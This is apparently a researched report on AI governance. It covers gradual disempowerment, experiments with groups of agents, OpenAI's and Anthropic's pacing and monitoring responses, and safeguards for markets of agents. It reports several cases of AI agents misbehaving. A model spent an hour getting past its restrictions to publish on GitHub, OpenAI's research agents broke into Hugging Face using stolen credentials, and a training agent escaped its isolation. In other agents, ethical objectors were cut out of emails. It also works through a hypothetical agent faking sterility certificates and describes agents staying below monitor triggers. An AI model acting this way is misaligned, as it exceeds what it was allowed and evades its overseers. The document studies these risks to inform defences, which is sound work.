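Critics of the argument expect keeping people in control to be only a small or temporary disadvantage, because a loyal AI can compete at full speed and still let people decide how to use the proceeds. Its defenders expect careful checking to remain expensive, so companies that skip it would keep an advantage. Companies and armies have already felt the pressure to delegate, but nobody has measured how large the disadvantage would be with highly capable agents.

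### Experiments with groups of agents

Researchers have begun to test whether agents that behave well alone also behave well in groups. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents choose between two opinions. At each step, one agent saw all the others' opinions and stated its own. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions.

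The chance that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed this formula:

P(m) = ½ × {tanh[β × (m + h)] + 1}

Here *m* runs from −1, when every agent holds the second opinion, to 1, when every agent holds the first. The model's own preference is *h*, and *β* measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. If 90% of the group holds the second opinion, the agent chooses the first only 6% of the time. A group that starts this lopsided stays that way, even though each agent slightly prefers the first opinion.

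With Google's Gemma 3 27B, a group could become trapped in this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs. The figure was about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. In one test, the researchers took a group of 50, added 35 agents that never changed their minds, and then removed them. The group kept the opinion that the added agents had pushed it towards. But when the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

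The experiment provides little evidence about whether loyal agents would harm their principals, because the agents had no principals and nothing was at stake. De Marzo and colleagues counted a group as misaligned when it settled on the opposite of the opinion it reached when it started evenly split. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that collective alignment needs separate testing, but it acknowledges that none of the studies it reviews established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

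*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) examines a setting closer to ordinary work, in which a manager agent divided a task among other agents that saw only their own parts. Requirements that the manager had not written into those parts tended to be lost. Some agents noticed ethical problems, but other agents often did not pass on their warnings, and in one case stopped copying the objectors into emails. Adding a reviewer could make this worse, because each agent could assume that ethics was another agent's job. The study shows how a company could drift from its principal's wishes, but it does not test competition between companies, because the agents all worked within one organisation.

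### Whether the losses reinforce each other

The fifth premise is meant to explain why people could not use one institution to repair another. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent money to influence both government policy and public attitudes. Repairs can also create new weaknesses. If AI eliminated wages, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the government for their living, while the government would depend less on them.

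Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Harmful ideologies have always needed living people to spread them, which limited how much damage they could do and still survive. AI systems could spread such ideas without depending on people's survival. Davidson finds this point convincing but expects consumers to limit the harm too, because they would still pay for most culture and would see that people who chose it badly were doing worse. Kulveit replied that culture also shapes what consumers want. Anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan already influence American political debate, even though their owners have little money.

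Davidson also describes the version of gradual disempowerment he finds most plausible, in which about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs compete for customers, and many people prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks. New ideologies justify giving AI systems resources to use as they like. People who want the truth can still buy honest AI, but they become a shrinking minority. There is some evidence that people would prefer flattering systems, since Claude's users gave higher ratings to the kinds of conversation that worried Sharma and colleagues. They add that teams of people and AI could express values that people working alone would not, and still win because they were more efficient.

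The links between institutions could also help people. Voters can regulate companies, and journalists can expose officials, so three healthy institutions might keep each other healthy. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for modelling only the feedback that makes matters worse and leaving out organised opposition, although people have often resisted new technologies or changed how others used them. Jedlička adds that people may react to what they expect AI to do before it happens, as when a rumour causes a run on a sound bank. This could lead to a sudden political conflict instead of a slow decline. Opposition might not solve the problem, though. Christiano also expected popular movements against AI but thought they would be badly directed.

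*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates one way the losses could reinforce each other. In the simulation, governments spend on visible crises and neglect prevention, so experts leave and officials delegate more decisions to AI, which leaves even fewer people able to question it. Simulated human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with some common safeguards. These figures follow from the assumptions in the equations and are not a forecast based on data. The fifth premise therefore rests mainly on argument, supported by historical examples of harm spreading from one institution to another.

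Estimates of the danger differ widely. In 2024 Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. Neither figure comes from a model or data.

Davidson also argues that most work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because people will understand the problem better once it begins and will have capable AI to help them. He adds that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a serious mistake, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Waiting is reasonable if people can still change course once they see the evidence. But the process Kulveit and colleagues describe would weaken the institutions people would need to respond.

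## What the scenario changes in safety planning

Waiting for evidence makes sense only if it arrives while people can still use it. OpenAI's 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* assumes that it will. The company now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment, when AI went from solving toy problems to changing the world. Developers who expect this can only rehearse for that moment and treat weak systems with more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI did when it at first withheld GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

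OpenAI calls the resulting policy iterative deployment. A developer releases successive AI systems and uses what it learns from each one to make the next one safer. On this view, releasing a system improves safety because real use reveals problems that laboratory tests miss.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model that could work by itself for very long periods. In one test, the model's instructions were to post its results only on the company's messaging system. The benchmark's own rules called for publishing them on the code-sharing site GitHub, so the model spent an hour getting past its restrictions and published them there too. In other cases, each step looked acceptable, but together the steps led to something OpenAI would not have approved.

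OpenAI suspended access and turned these failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

### When progress is too fast to learn from

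The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which gives its author's views rather than the institute's. The essay points out that OpenAI also expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s. Developers might predict every step of such a change correctly and still have no time to act on their predictions. The essay takes OpenAI to mean that centuries of change will fit into a few years, but OpenAI says only that the transformation will start within a few years.

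People also have to survive their errors to learn from them. The essay considers the theory that more intelligent minds have a powerful advantage over less intelligent ones. People could test this by building a superintelligence and competing with it, but nobody has a scientific duty to run an experiment that might kill everyone. The fate of other species since humans appeared is already evidence for the theory.

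The essay also argues that OpenAI has the burden of proof. The company hopes more capable AI will help it align superintelligence, but admits this is "not yet proven". Nobody knows whether AI will be able to solve alignment before it is able to cause a catastrophe.

OpenAI's statement describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones, which concedes part of the argument. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, accepts iterative deployment for current models, but only if developers also use it to find out when to stop. He thinks safety methods could stop working just as failures become more dangerous, because greater capability could cause both. The worries about GPT-2 proved unfounded, but he defends the decision to check while OpenAI could still switch the model off. A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have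 downloaded it, so releasing one calls for more caution.

### The approximate continuity assumption

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) states a more precise version of OpenAI's assumption. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capability will not make large jumps if the inputs to AI development, such as computing power and research effort, grow gradually. The assumption is about inputs rather than calendar time, so progress could still accelerate as AI takes over research, as the paper acknowledges.

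DeepMind's plan depends on the assumption that AI advances gradually, because its researchers want to try safety methods on current models and fix the flaws before the stakes rise. Tests for dangerous abilities also have to give a warning before a model is fully capable of doing harm.

If a developer tests its models each time effective compute triples, it would run about eight tests during a takeoff, using Davidson's best guess of a 10,000-fold increase. The tests would be about four months apart in a three-year takeoff but two weeks apart in a four-month one, even though approximate continuity still holds.

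The assumption would fail if a single discovery were worth a hundredfold increase in effective compute. The next model would then skip about four of the eight tests. Davidson gave a real discontinuity only about a 6% chance.

AI systems' behaviour can change suddenly even when their capabilities improve smoothly. In Christiano's scenario, for example, influence-seeking systems behave well until a revolt is likely to succeed. Tests of single models could also miss a jump in what a network of agents can do together.

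### Learning from the Hugging Face incident

A warning shot is a harmful but recoverable incident that leads people to act against a larger danger. People can learn enough from such an incident only if four conditions hold:

1. They notice the failure and understand its cause.
2. They can recover from it.
3. It resembles the failures that more capable systems would cause later.
4. They act on it soon enough.

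If each condition has an 80% chance of holding, given that the previous ones do, all four hold only 41% of the time.

OpenAI called its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 a "warning shot", according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026). The internal service that the agents used as a message board became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. Agents that put less strain on the service might have escaped notice for longer. OpenAI admits in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not been monitoring every run in which models used tools.

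Investigators could learn why the agents acted as they did because the agents had written down their reasoning. That may not always work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports Pachocki's warning that a model's reasoning does not always reveal its motives.

The incident was recoverable because OpenAI could stop the agents and rebuild its systems. It also seems not to have been an isolated case. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that models from Anthropic and Meta had also accessed real organisations during tests. But in every known case, somebody caught the model. A more capable system might wait for a better opportunity or hide what it was doing, and repairs based on the known cases might not stop it.

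OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restarted them one by one under stricter controls. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. New monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. If staff could not confirm within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity.

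On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and people began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took about two and a half hours. If this was a highest-priority alert, the response took far longer than the August rule allowed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

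By then, the company had concluded that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any such training run on a leading model (OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, September 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with a safety review between stages. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains its most advanced models without internet access and has its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. This system would not have shortened the time people took to decide to intervene in September.

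MIRI's essay quotes a similar 2015 proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to develop advanced AI only on computers cut off from any network. Altman doubted this would prevent anything except accidental errors. OpenAI's newer rules are more elaborate, but they still have to work against models that may be better at hacking than the people who designed the barriers.

About four and a half months passed between the start of OpenAI's response and the November document. Many of the repairs came sooner, but some took months. If capability were doubling every two months, models would become almost five times as capable in four and a half months. A response that was fast enough in 2026 could therefore be too slow during an intelligence explosion.

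Anthropic said its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were delaying or restricting some releases, but neither stopped development.

### Proposals to limit the pace

Less than a month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The proposal also includes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and wider government powers over the pace of development. He opposes stopping altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build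 powerful AI first.

Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model more capable than any before it and using that model for research on improving later ones. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

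A fixed wait has a useful property, which is that it slows development most when development is fastest. Suppose a developer cannot start on its next model without the help of the latest one:

| Days to build the next model | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | 379 | 425 | 455 |
| 30 | 44 | 90 | 120 |

A 60-to-90-day wait adds 16% to 25% to the time between models if they are a year apart, but makes it three to four times as long if they are a month apart. The real delay would be shorter because the developer could keep working with its previous model during the wait.

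The time is valuable only if it is long enough to find serious faults. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face incident 52 days after it began responding. Investigators might have understood the main problem much earlier, but 14 days is little time to find a fault that is slow to appear.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days absurdly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when the driver needs to stop. He supposes that AI might need six more generations after it begins to improve itself. Six waits of 14 days would total only 12 weeks, compared with 12 to 18 months under the proposed law.

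Another objection concerns who decides. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, especially when Amodei's company is winning the race. Waiting voluntarily also puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals do not wait. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* therefore calls for joint action by companies and government measures that change their incentives.

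These proposals mainly address an intelligence explosion. A hospital group could keep handing decisions to existing agents during a 90-day wait, and so could its competitors. Slower development would give courts, voters and regulators more time to respond to gradual disempowerment, but it would not give organisations a reason to keep people in charge.

### Which measures help in which scenario

Some measures are useful however AI arrives, while others depend heavily on the scenario:

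| Measure | Sudden takeoff | Economy of agents | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning single models | May decide the outcome, possibly at the first attempt | Prevents deliberate harm by agents, but loyal agents can still produce bad results together | Stops one fault from spreading to every copy |
| Security inside laboratories | Keeps the leading system from escaping or being stolen | Protects models that millions of customers will use | Has to be ready before training starts |
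| Tests of groups of agents | Show how a developer's own research agents behave together | Reveal collusion, conflict and correlated failure | Find faults that tests of single agents miss |
| Human fallbacks | Do little against a system that can overpower people | Let organisations switch agents off | Limit damage from ordinary breakdowns |
| Resilient institutions | Help mainly before takeoff, by improving decisions about it | Keep mistakes recoverable for years | Strengthen defences against hacking and disease |
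| Limits on pace | Give developers time before a decisive step | Give institutions time to adapt | Work best when rivals accept them too |

The usefulness of human fallbacks differs most between gradual spread and a sudden takeoff. Experienced buyers can take over when a hospital's AI purchasing agent fails, but they cannot help if one AI system has gained control of the government.

Laboratories already run very large groups of agents, so tests of groups are useful even without an economy of agents. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on the Navier-Stokes problem. The company cites such set-ups as one reason for stricter controls during research, since they can be larger than anything its customers use.

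The value of better cybersecurity depends unusually little on whether advanced AI spreads gradually or arrives in one sudden takeoff. Fixing security flaws now would protect hospitals from criminals' agents and would also make it harder for a single escaped system to spread.

### A choice between two measures

A government may not be able to pay for everything. In this illustrative example, it can afford only one of two measures. Measure X, such as very strict security at the leading laboratories, reduces the risk of catastrophe by four percentage points, but only in a sudden takeoff. Measure Y, such as stronger public institutions, reduces it by one point in either scenario. If *q* is the chance of a sudden takeoff, then

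expected benefit of X = 4 × q

expected benefit of Y = 1

X is therefore better when *q* is above 25%. A government that thinks a sudden takeoff is unlikely might still choose X, because X helps much more when it does help.

The answer changes if one measure can wait or if the other comes too late:

| Assumption | X is better when the chance of a sudden takeoff is above |
|---|---|
| The original example | 25% |
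| The government can start Y later, at half its effect, if takeoff proves gradual | 14% |
| X is ready in time for only half of sudden takeoffs | 50% |
| X is irreversible and adds one point of risk in a gradual takeoff | 40% |

In the second row, choosing X first gives the government a partial second chance, which it would not have after a sudden takeoff. The expected benefit is therefore 4*q* + 0.5 × (1 − *q*). The last row could apply if strict security concentrated AI in one laboratory and people could not later break up its power. The expected benefit of X is then 4*q* − (1 − *q*).

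People who have studied the question disagree enough to change the decision. Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff favours X in the first two rows and Y in the others. Davidson's estimate of a 10% chance of a takeoff shorter than four months favours Y in all four. Their definitions differ, and neither quite matches a takeoff that one system wins, so a planner could not use either number directly.

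### A broad portfolio or the leading laboratories

Dafoe argues for spreading effort widely, because nobody knows which of the three perspectives on AI will matter most. He wants a broad field with connections to computer science, social science and government. He also thinks a detailed plan for the international control of AI is almost certain to fail if it is written many years in advance. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee an arms race. But the attempt to control nuclear weapons in 1945 and 1946 depended on spies, personalities and technical details that Wells could not have known.

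Planning can still produce people who are ready to act, and they could be useful whether advanced AI spreads gradually or arrives suddenly. Dafoe guesses that about 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from the expertise, contacts and credibility it builds, and the rest from its direct findings.

Dafoe also explains that the more someone expects one system to improve itself rapidly and gain a decisive advantage, the more sense it makes to concentrate on helping the groups most likely to build it. A good safety team at the right company could then matter more than a hundred teams elsewhere. Concentrating has some advantages in an economy of agents too, because a few companies supply the leading models and can repair every copy they host.

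The right company may be hard to identify, though, and helping it could speed up the race. Amodei argues that a leading company can raise standards across the industry. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become more interested in the practice. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that raising standards this way isn't worth the acceleration if even the best company's standards are far too low.

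The worked example forced an all-or-nothing choice, but a government can usually divide its money. Suppose half the money achieves three-quarters of each measure's effect, because the most useful steps come first. Splitting the money then has an expected benefit of

3 × q + 0.75

This is better than spending everything on X unless *q* is above 75%, and better than spending everything on Y unless *q* is below about 8%, so Dafoe's portfolio is the best choice across most of the range. Concentrating the spending would usually be better for measures that work only when complete, since half a security programme may achieve almost nothing if attackers can exploit the missing half.

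### Signs that should change the plan

Several observable signs could show which scenario is developing:

| What to watch | Sign of a sudden takeoff | Sign of an economy of agents |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's margin over its rivals | Grows from months towards years, or grows sharply in capability | Stays small or shrinks |
| Private and public models | The gap in capability widens | Developers sell models soon after training them |
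| AI research | Agents supply the important ideas | People still supply most of them |
| Time for capability to double | Falls with each new model | Stays roughly the same |
| Serious incidents | Mostly begin inside laboratories | Mostly involve agents with different principals |
| Organisations' dependence on agents | Low when the most capable systems appear | So high that few organisations could switch them off |

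The evidence in late 2026 is mixed. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic and the break-in by OpenAI's research agents point towards a sudden takeoff, while the short lag of open-weight models and the continuing need for human research ideas point towards gradual spread. A single sign can also be misleading. For example, a developer might delay a release because of a safety problem, which would widen the gap between private and public models without any intelligence explosion.

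Most signs of an economy of agents would appear in business surveys, court cases and market data, but the most important signs of a sudden takeoff would appear first inside a few companies. Planners therefore need evaluators with access to unreleased models and permission to report what they find.

A government could also decide in advance how to respond to signs that AI progress is speeding up. It might require a 90-day wait if evaluators find that capability is doubling twice as fast as the year before, and lift the requirement if later measurements show a false alarm. Having the rule already in place would save time when there might be only weeks to act. It would also be harder for a company that was ahead to argue that the evidence was still too uncertain.

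## Rules and infrastructure for markets of agents

Governments can also write rules in advance for agents' ordinary dealings, including who may trade, what records they must keep and who pays when something goes wrong. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues classify markets of agents by whether somebody designed them and by their "permeability", meaning how freely they connect to the human economy.

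| | Closed to the human economy | Open to the human economy |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | A simulation such as Magentic Marketplace | A market that admits only registered agents and limits what they can do outside it |
| Unplanned | Agents that trade mostly with each other because dealing with people is too awkward | Agents that use ordinary shops, banks and websites |

Tomašev and colleagues expect an unplanned, open agent economy by default, in which rules would have to be made after agents are already operating. The operator of a designed market can set conditions before admitting any agent.

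A designed market could also try to make trade fairer. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which their agents could spend on shared resources such as computing power. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered an auction fair if nobody afterwards preferred another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. But equal budgets do not make agents equally good at bidding, as Anthropic's office market showed.

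### Insulation and usefulness

A crash could not spread from a completely closed market, but such a market would be useless because its agents could not, for example, pay a real supplier for hospital gloves. Every connection that makes the market useful could also let problems spread beyond it, which *Distributional AGI Safety* calls the "leakage problem".

In that paper, Tomašev and colleagues propose a compromise. Agents would get outside information only through approved gateways, and people would check payments, messages and computer code before they took effect outside the market. The human check is the weakness, because agents could send more requests than people can read, or manipulate the people who read them.

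A separate currency for agents would also provide some insulation. Suppose agents hold $10 billion worth of it, and the exchange converts at most $50 million a day into dollars. If confidence collapsed, withdrawing everything would take 200 days instead of a few minutes, which would give regulators time to respond. But a hospital group that needed its money to pay nurses might have to wait too.

No single company or regulator can decide how open the market is. If one bank converts the currency without limit, a crash can spread through that bank, however careful the others are. That bank may also win customers from the others, so each bank has a reason to drop the limit even if all of them would prefer to keep it. Insulating the market therefore requires an agreement or a law.

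### How the main safeguards work and fail

*Distributional AGI Safety* describes more than two dozen safeguards in four layers: the design of the market, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and law. Even imperfect layers can provide strong protection together if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each one misses 10% of harmful transactions. If the misses are independent, only one harmful transaction in 10,000 gets past all four. If every layer relies on AI systems that miss the same kinds of harm, as many as one in ten could get through.

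The first safeguard is identity, because most of the others depend on it. Each agent signs its actions with a cryptographic key, a secret code that others cannot feasibly guess. A registry links the key to a legal owner, and links any agents that the agent creates to the same owner. The market can then reject unsigned orders, and a victim knows whom to sue. This fails if somebody steals a key or registers agents to a company with no money. KQED, a public broadcaster, reports that OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials, among other things, to break into Hugging Face.

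Transaction records let investigators trace a harmful result back to the decision that caused it. Each entry contains a code calculated from the previous entry, so anyone who altered an old entry would leave a visible mismatch. But the codes don't stop an agent from recording something false. If forty agents contributed to a decision, the records may also not show whose contribution mattered.

A good reputation gives an agent something to lose, but a dishonest owner can fake one by having its own agents trade with each other and report that every deal went well. Monitors can look for such circular trades. Hadfield and Koh add that it is unclear how long records should last. A permanent blacklist could ruin an agent over one accidental breach, and records kept for a long time could send too much business to a few established agents.

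An agent could also pay a deposit before it takes on a high-stakes task, and lose the money if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. If a cheat keeps what it gains and risks only its deposit, cheating does not pay when

deposit > gain from cheating ÷ chance of detection

An agent that could gain $40,000 by cheating and has a 50% chance of being caught would need a deposit of more than $80,000. Many honest small businesses could not afford that.

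Circuit breakers slow or stop trading when something unusual happens, as the five-second pause did in the Flash Crash. The trigger might be a sudden rise in transactions or one group of agents buying up most of the computing power. The response could range from limiting a single agent to pausing all non-essential trade. Agents that know the trigger can stay just below it, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend hidden triggers that change. But honest traders then cannot tell what will get them suspended.

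Charges for harm to others work like a pollution tax. In one example, an agent adds information to a shared database, and 95% of it repeats what is already there. This makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate, so the agent pays a high fee. A tiny charge on every message could also discourage spam. At one cent each, an agent that negotiates with 20 messages pays 20 cents, while one that sends 10 million pays $100,000. The right price is hard to set because repeated information is sometimes a useful backup, and nobody can charge accurately for a harm they have not noticed.

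Finally, monitors can watch groups of agents for signs of collusion or of patchwork AGI, such as a sudden rise in the group's abilities. But agents can copy or delete themselves and act through others, which makes the group hard to identify. Sellers that have learned to keep prices high without communicating leave no messages for a monitor to find.

### One bad sale

Suppose a small medical supplier tells its agent to double its sales. Without anyone at the supplier knowing, the agent buys a cheap batch of non-sterile gloves and offers them to fifty hospital groups as sterile surgical gloves, at $40,000 an order.

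| Safeguard | What happens |
|---|---|
| Identity | The agent has a valid key and a real owner, so the hospitals' agents accept its offers |
| Reputation | Two years of good deliveries count in its favour |
| Deposit | The market holds $100,000, but the agent cares only about its sales target |
| Contract check | An AI judge accepts a false certificate of sterility and releases the payments |
| Circuit breaker | The agent makes 12 sales in an hour instead of its usual two a day, which triggers a pause |
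| Records | Investigators trace the false certificate to the agent and its owner |

The circuit breaker stops the sales after the hospitals have paid $480,000, when they could have paid $2 million without it. But it detects only unusual speed, so somebody still has to test the gloves. If the agent had kept to two sales a day, it could have made all fifty in 25 days without triggering a pause.

The hospitals recover the $100,000 deposit. The supplier's insurance pays $200,000, and a court seizes the $80,000 that the supplier has left. The hospitals lose the remaining $100,000, and any patient who caught an infection would compete with them for the same money. The market could have prevented even the first sale by holding the payment until a person had tested a sample, but that would also have delayed every honest sale of surgical gloves.

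### Why safer agents can lose business

Safety checks take computing power and time, so a safer agent may cost more. If buyers cannot tell which agents are safe, they will not pay extra for a safer one, and its developer may go out of business, a problem economists call adverse selection.

Suppose a safe agent costs $130 a month to provide and is worth $160 to a buyer. An unsafe one costs $80 and is worth $90. If half the agents are safe and buyers cannot tell which, an agent is worth $125 on average to a buyer. Developers of safe agents cannot cover their costs at that price, so they leave the market. Buyers are left with unsafe agents, even though they would have paid for safe ones.

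Hadfield and Koh describe a more extreme example, a model by Ely and Szentes (2023) in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. If buyers cannot perfectly distinguish normal machines from ones that multiply faster, the faster ones take over. Eventually machines produce only other machines, and people have nothing to consume.

Certification could solve the problem if the test fails enough unsafe agents. Suppose equal numbers of safe and unsafe agents take it and every safe one passes. If 20% of the unsafe ones also pass, a certified agent is worth about $148 on average, which is enough to keep safe developers in business. If 80% of them pass, it is worth only about $129, and the safe developers leave again. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that people can't always estimate the risks of a complex task in advance.

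Certification does not help much if the agent harms someone other than the buyer. Suppose an unsafe agent has a one-in-10,000 chance each month of causing $600,000 of damage to strangers, an average of $60 a month. If its developer were liable, the unsafe agent would effectively cost $140 a month instead of $80, so the safe agent would be cheaper. But if the developer has only $100,000, a court cannot collect more than that, so the expected cost of liability falls to $10 a month and the unsafe agent is cheaper again.

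Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive, because an insurer would charge the developer about $60 a month for the unsafe agent and much less for the safe one. To set these prices, the insurer needs data on how often agents fail. It also needs failures to be mostly independent. An insurer that covers 10,000 unsafe agents expects one claim a month, which the premiums would cover. If the agents share a model and all fail at once, the claims come to $6 billion, or 10,000 months of premiums. A government might have to cover losses that large, which would give it its own reason to demand safer agents.

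### Legal identity and companies run by agents

Markets also depend on institutions that most people take for granted. Hadfield and Koh give the example of legal identity. In the fourth century BC, the Qin state in China imposed surnames so that it could tax and conscript people. In ancient Athens, a man had to be a registered citizen to own land or enforce a contract in court. Companies today register so that others can sue them, which makes people more willing to do business with them. AI agents have no comparable system.

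The law could make a registered owner responsible for everything an agent does. But courts rarely hold people liable for harm they could not foresee or prevent, and a principal is usually liable only for acts within the authority it gave or appeared to give. If the principal told the agent to "go make $1 million", it is hard to say where that authority ends. The law could instead make agents legal persons with their own assets, which courts could seize. Hadfield and Koh also suggest that agents may need licences to work in fields such as law and finance, much as people do.

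Arbel and colleagues propose an AI-run company called an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. It would have a registered human owner and assets that a court could seize, and it could make contracts and be sued in its own name.

The agent in charge would hold the A-corp's master key and give other agents tokens that let them do particular things. In the story about the home internet connection, one copy of Claude might get a token to inspect the network but not change it, and another a token to spend up to $100. A bank would only need to check that the token was valid and covered the payment, not how many agents were involved or whether they were all the same Claude. If something went wrong, investigators could follow the tokens back to the A-corp and its owner.

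Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to regulate themselves. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so those in charge of an A-corp would share control only with agents whose goals matched theirs. An A-corp that chose the wrong agents would waste its resources and eventually go bankrupt. The surviving A-corps would have fairly stable goals and resources to lose, so penalties could influence them.

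A weakness is that owners would normally risk only what they invested. Somebody could put $1,000 into an A-corp capable of causing $1 million of damage. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already hold the owners of ordinary companies personally liable in some cases, and that the law could go further if necessary. Compulsory insurance would be another solution.

Arbel and colleagues also doubt that enough people would use A-corps voluntarily, so they want the law to require agents to carry credentials and businesses to check them. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to check its credentials. In an illegal sale, both sides may prefer to stay anonymous. Other businesses may avoid checking so that nobody can blame them for what they would have found.

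The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning companies run by algorithms, because they would be useful mainly for crime. Another objection is that successful A-corps would accumulate wealth and speed up gradual disempowerment. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits from automation will go somewhere anyway, perhaps to a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and share the money. People could also vote to keep AI out of critical sectors.

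This reply assumes that governments will keep responding to voters, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. An A-corp with billions of dollars could also pay for lobbying. Its owners could keep the wealth in human hands by taking the profits as dividends, but Arbel and colleagues think some owners might let their AI managers spend part of the money on the managers' own goals. The objection is strongest against letting AI managers do this. A government could require registration, tokens and insurance without allowing agents to build up their own wealth.

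### What existed at the end of 2026

Few binding rules dealt specifically with agents:

| Measure | Status | Relevance to agents |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with requirements taking effect in stages | Applies to agents through its general rules on AI |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Requires leading developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks |
| Wyoming and Tennessee company laws | Binding | Recognise some organisations that an algorithm governs |
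| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary | Advises organisations to limit agents' access and keep people accountable |
| Agent2Agent and Agent Payments Protocol | Voluntary industry standards | Help agents communicate and prove that a user approved a purchase |
| NIST's work on agent identity | Consultation | May lead to standards |
| A-corps and compulsory deposits | Proposals | No legal force |

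The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. For example, an agent that screens job applicants falls under the rules for AI in hiring, while the developer of its underlying model has its own duties. These rules cover particular systems and uses, so they may not prevent harm that arises when many lawful agents interact.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has asked banks, hospitals and schools about the difficulties of using agents. According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST's cybersecurity centre has also published a concept paper on how to identify agents and control what they are authorised to do. This is the groundwork for the registries and tokens that Arbel and colleagues want, but it does not oblige anyone to use them.

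SB 53 covers the risk that a model will escape its developer's control. The incidents it defines include a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so that definition probably does not cover the attack.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under laws that were not written for AI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of breaking the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state also wants the court to end an alleged public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares.

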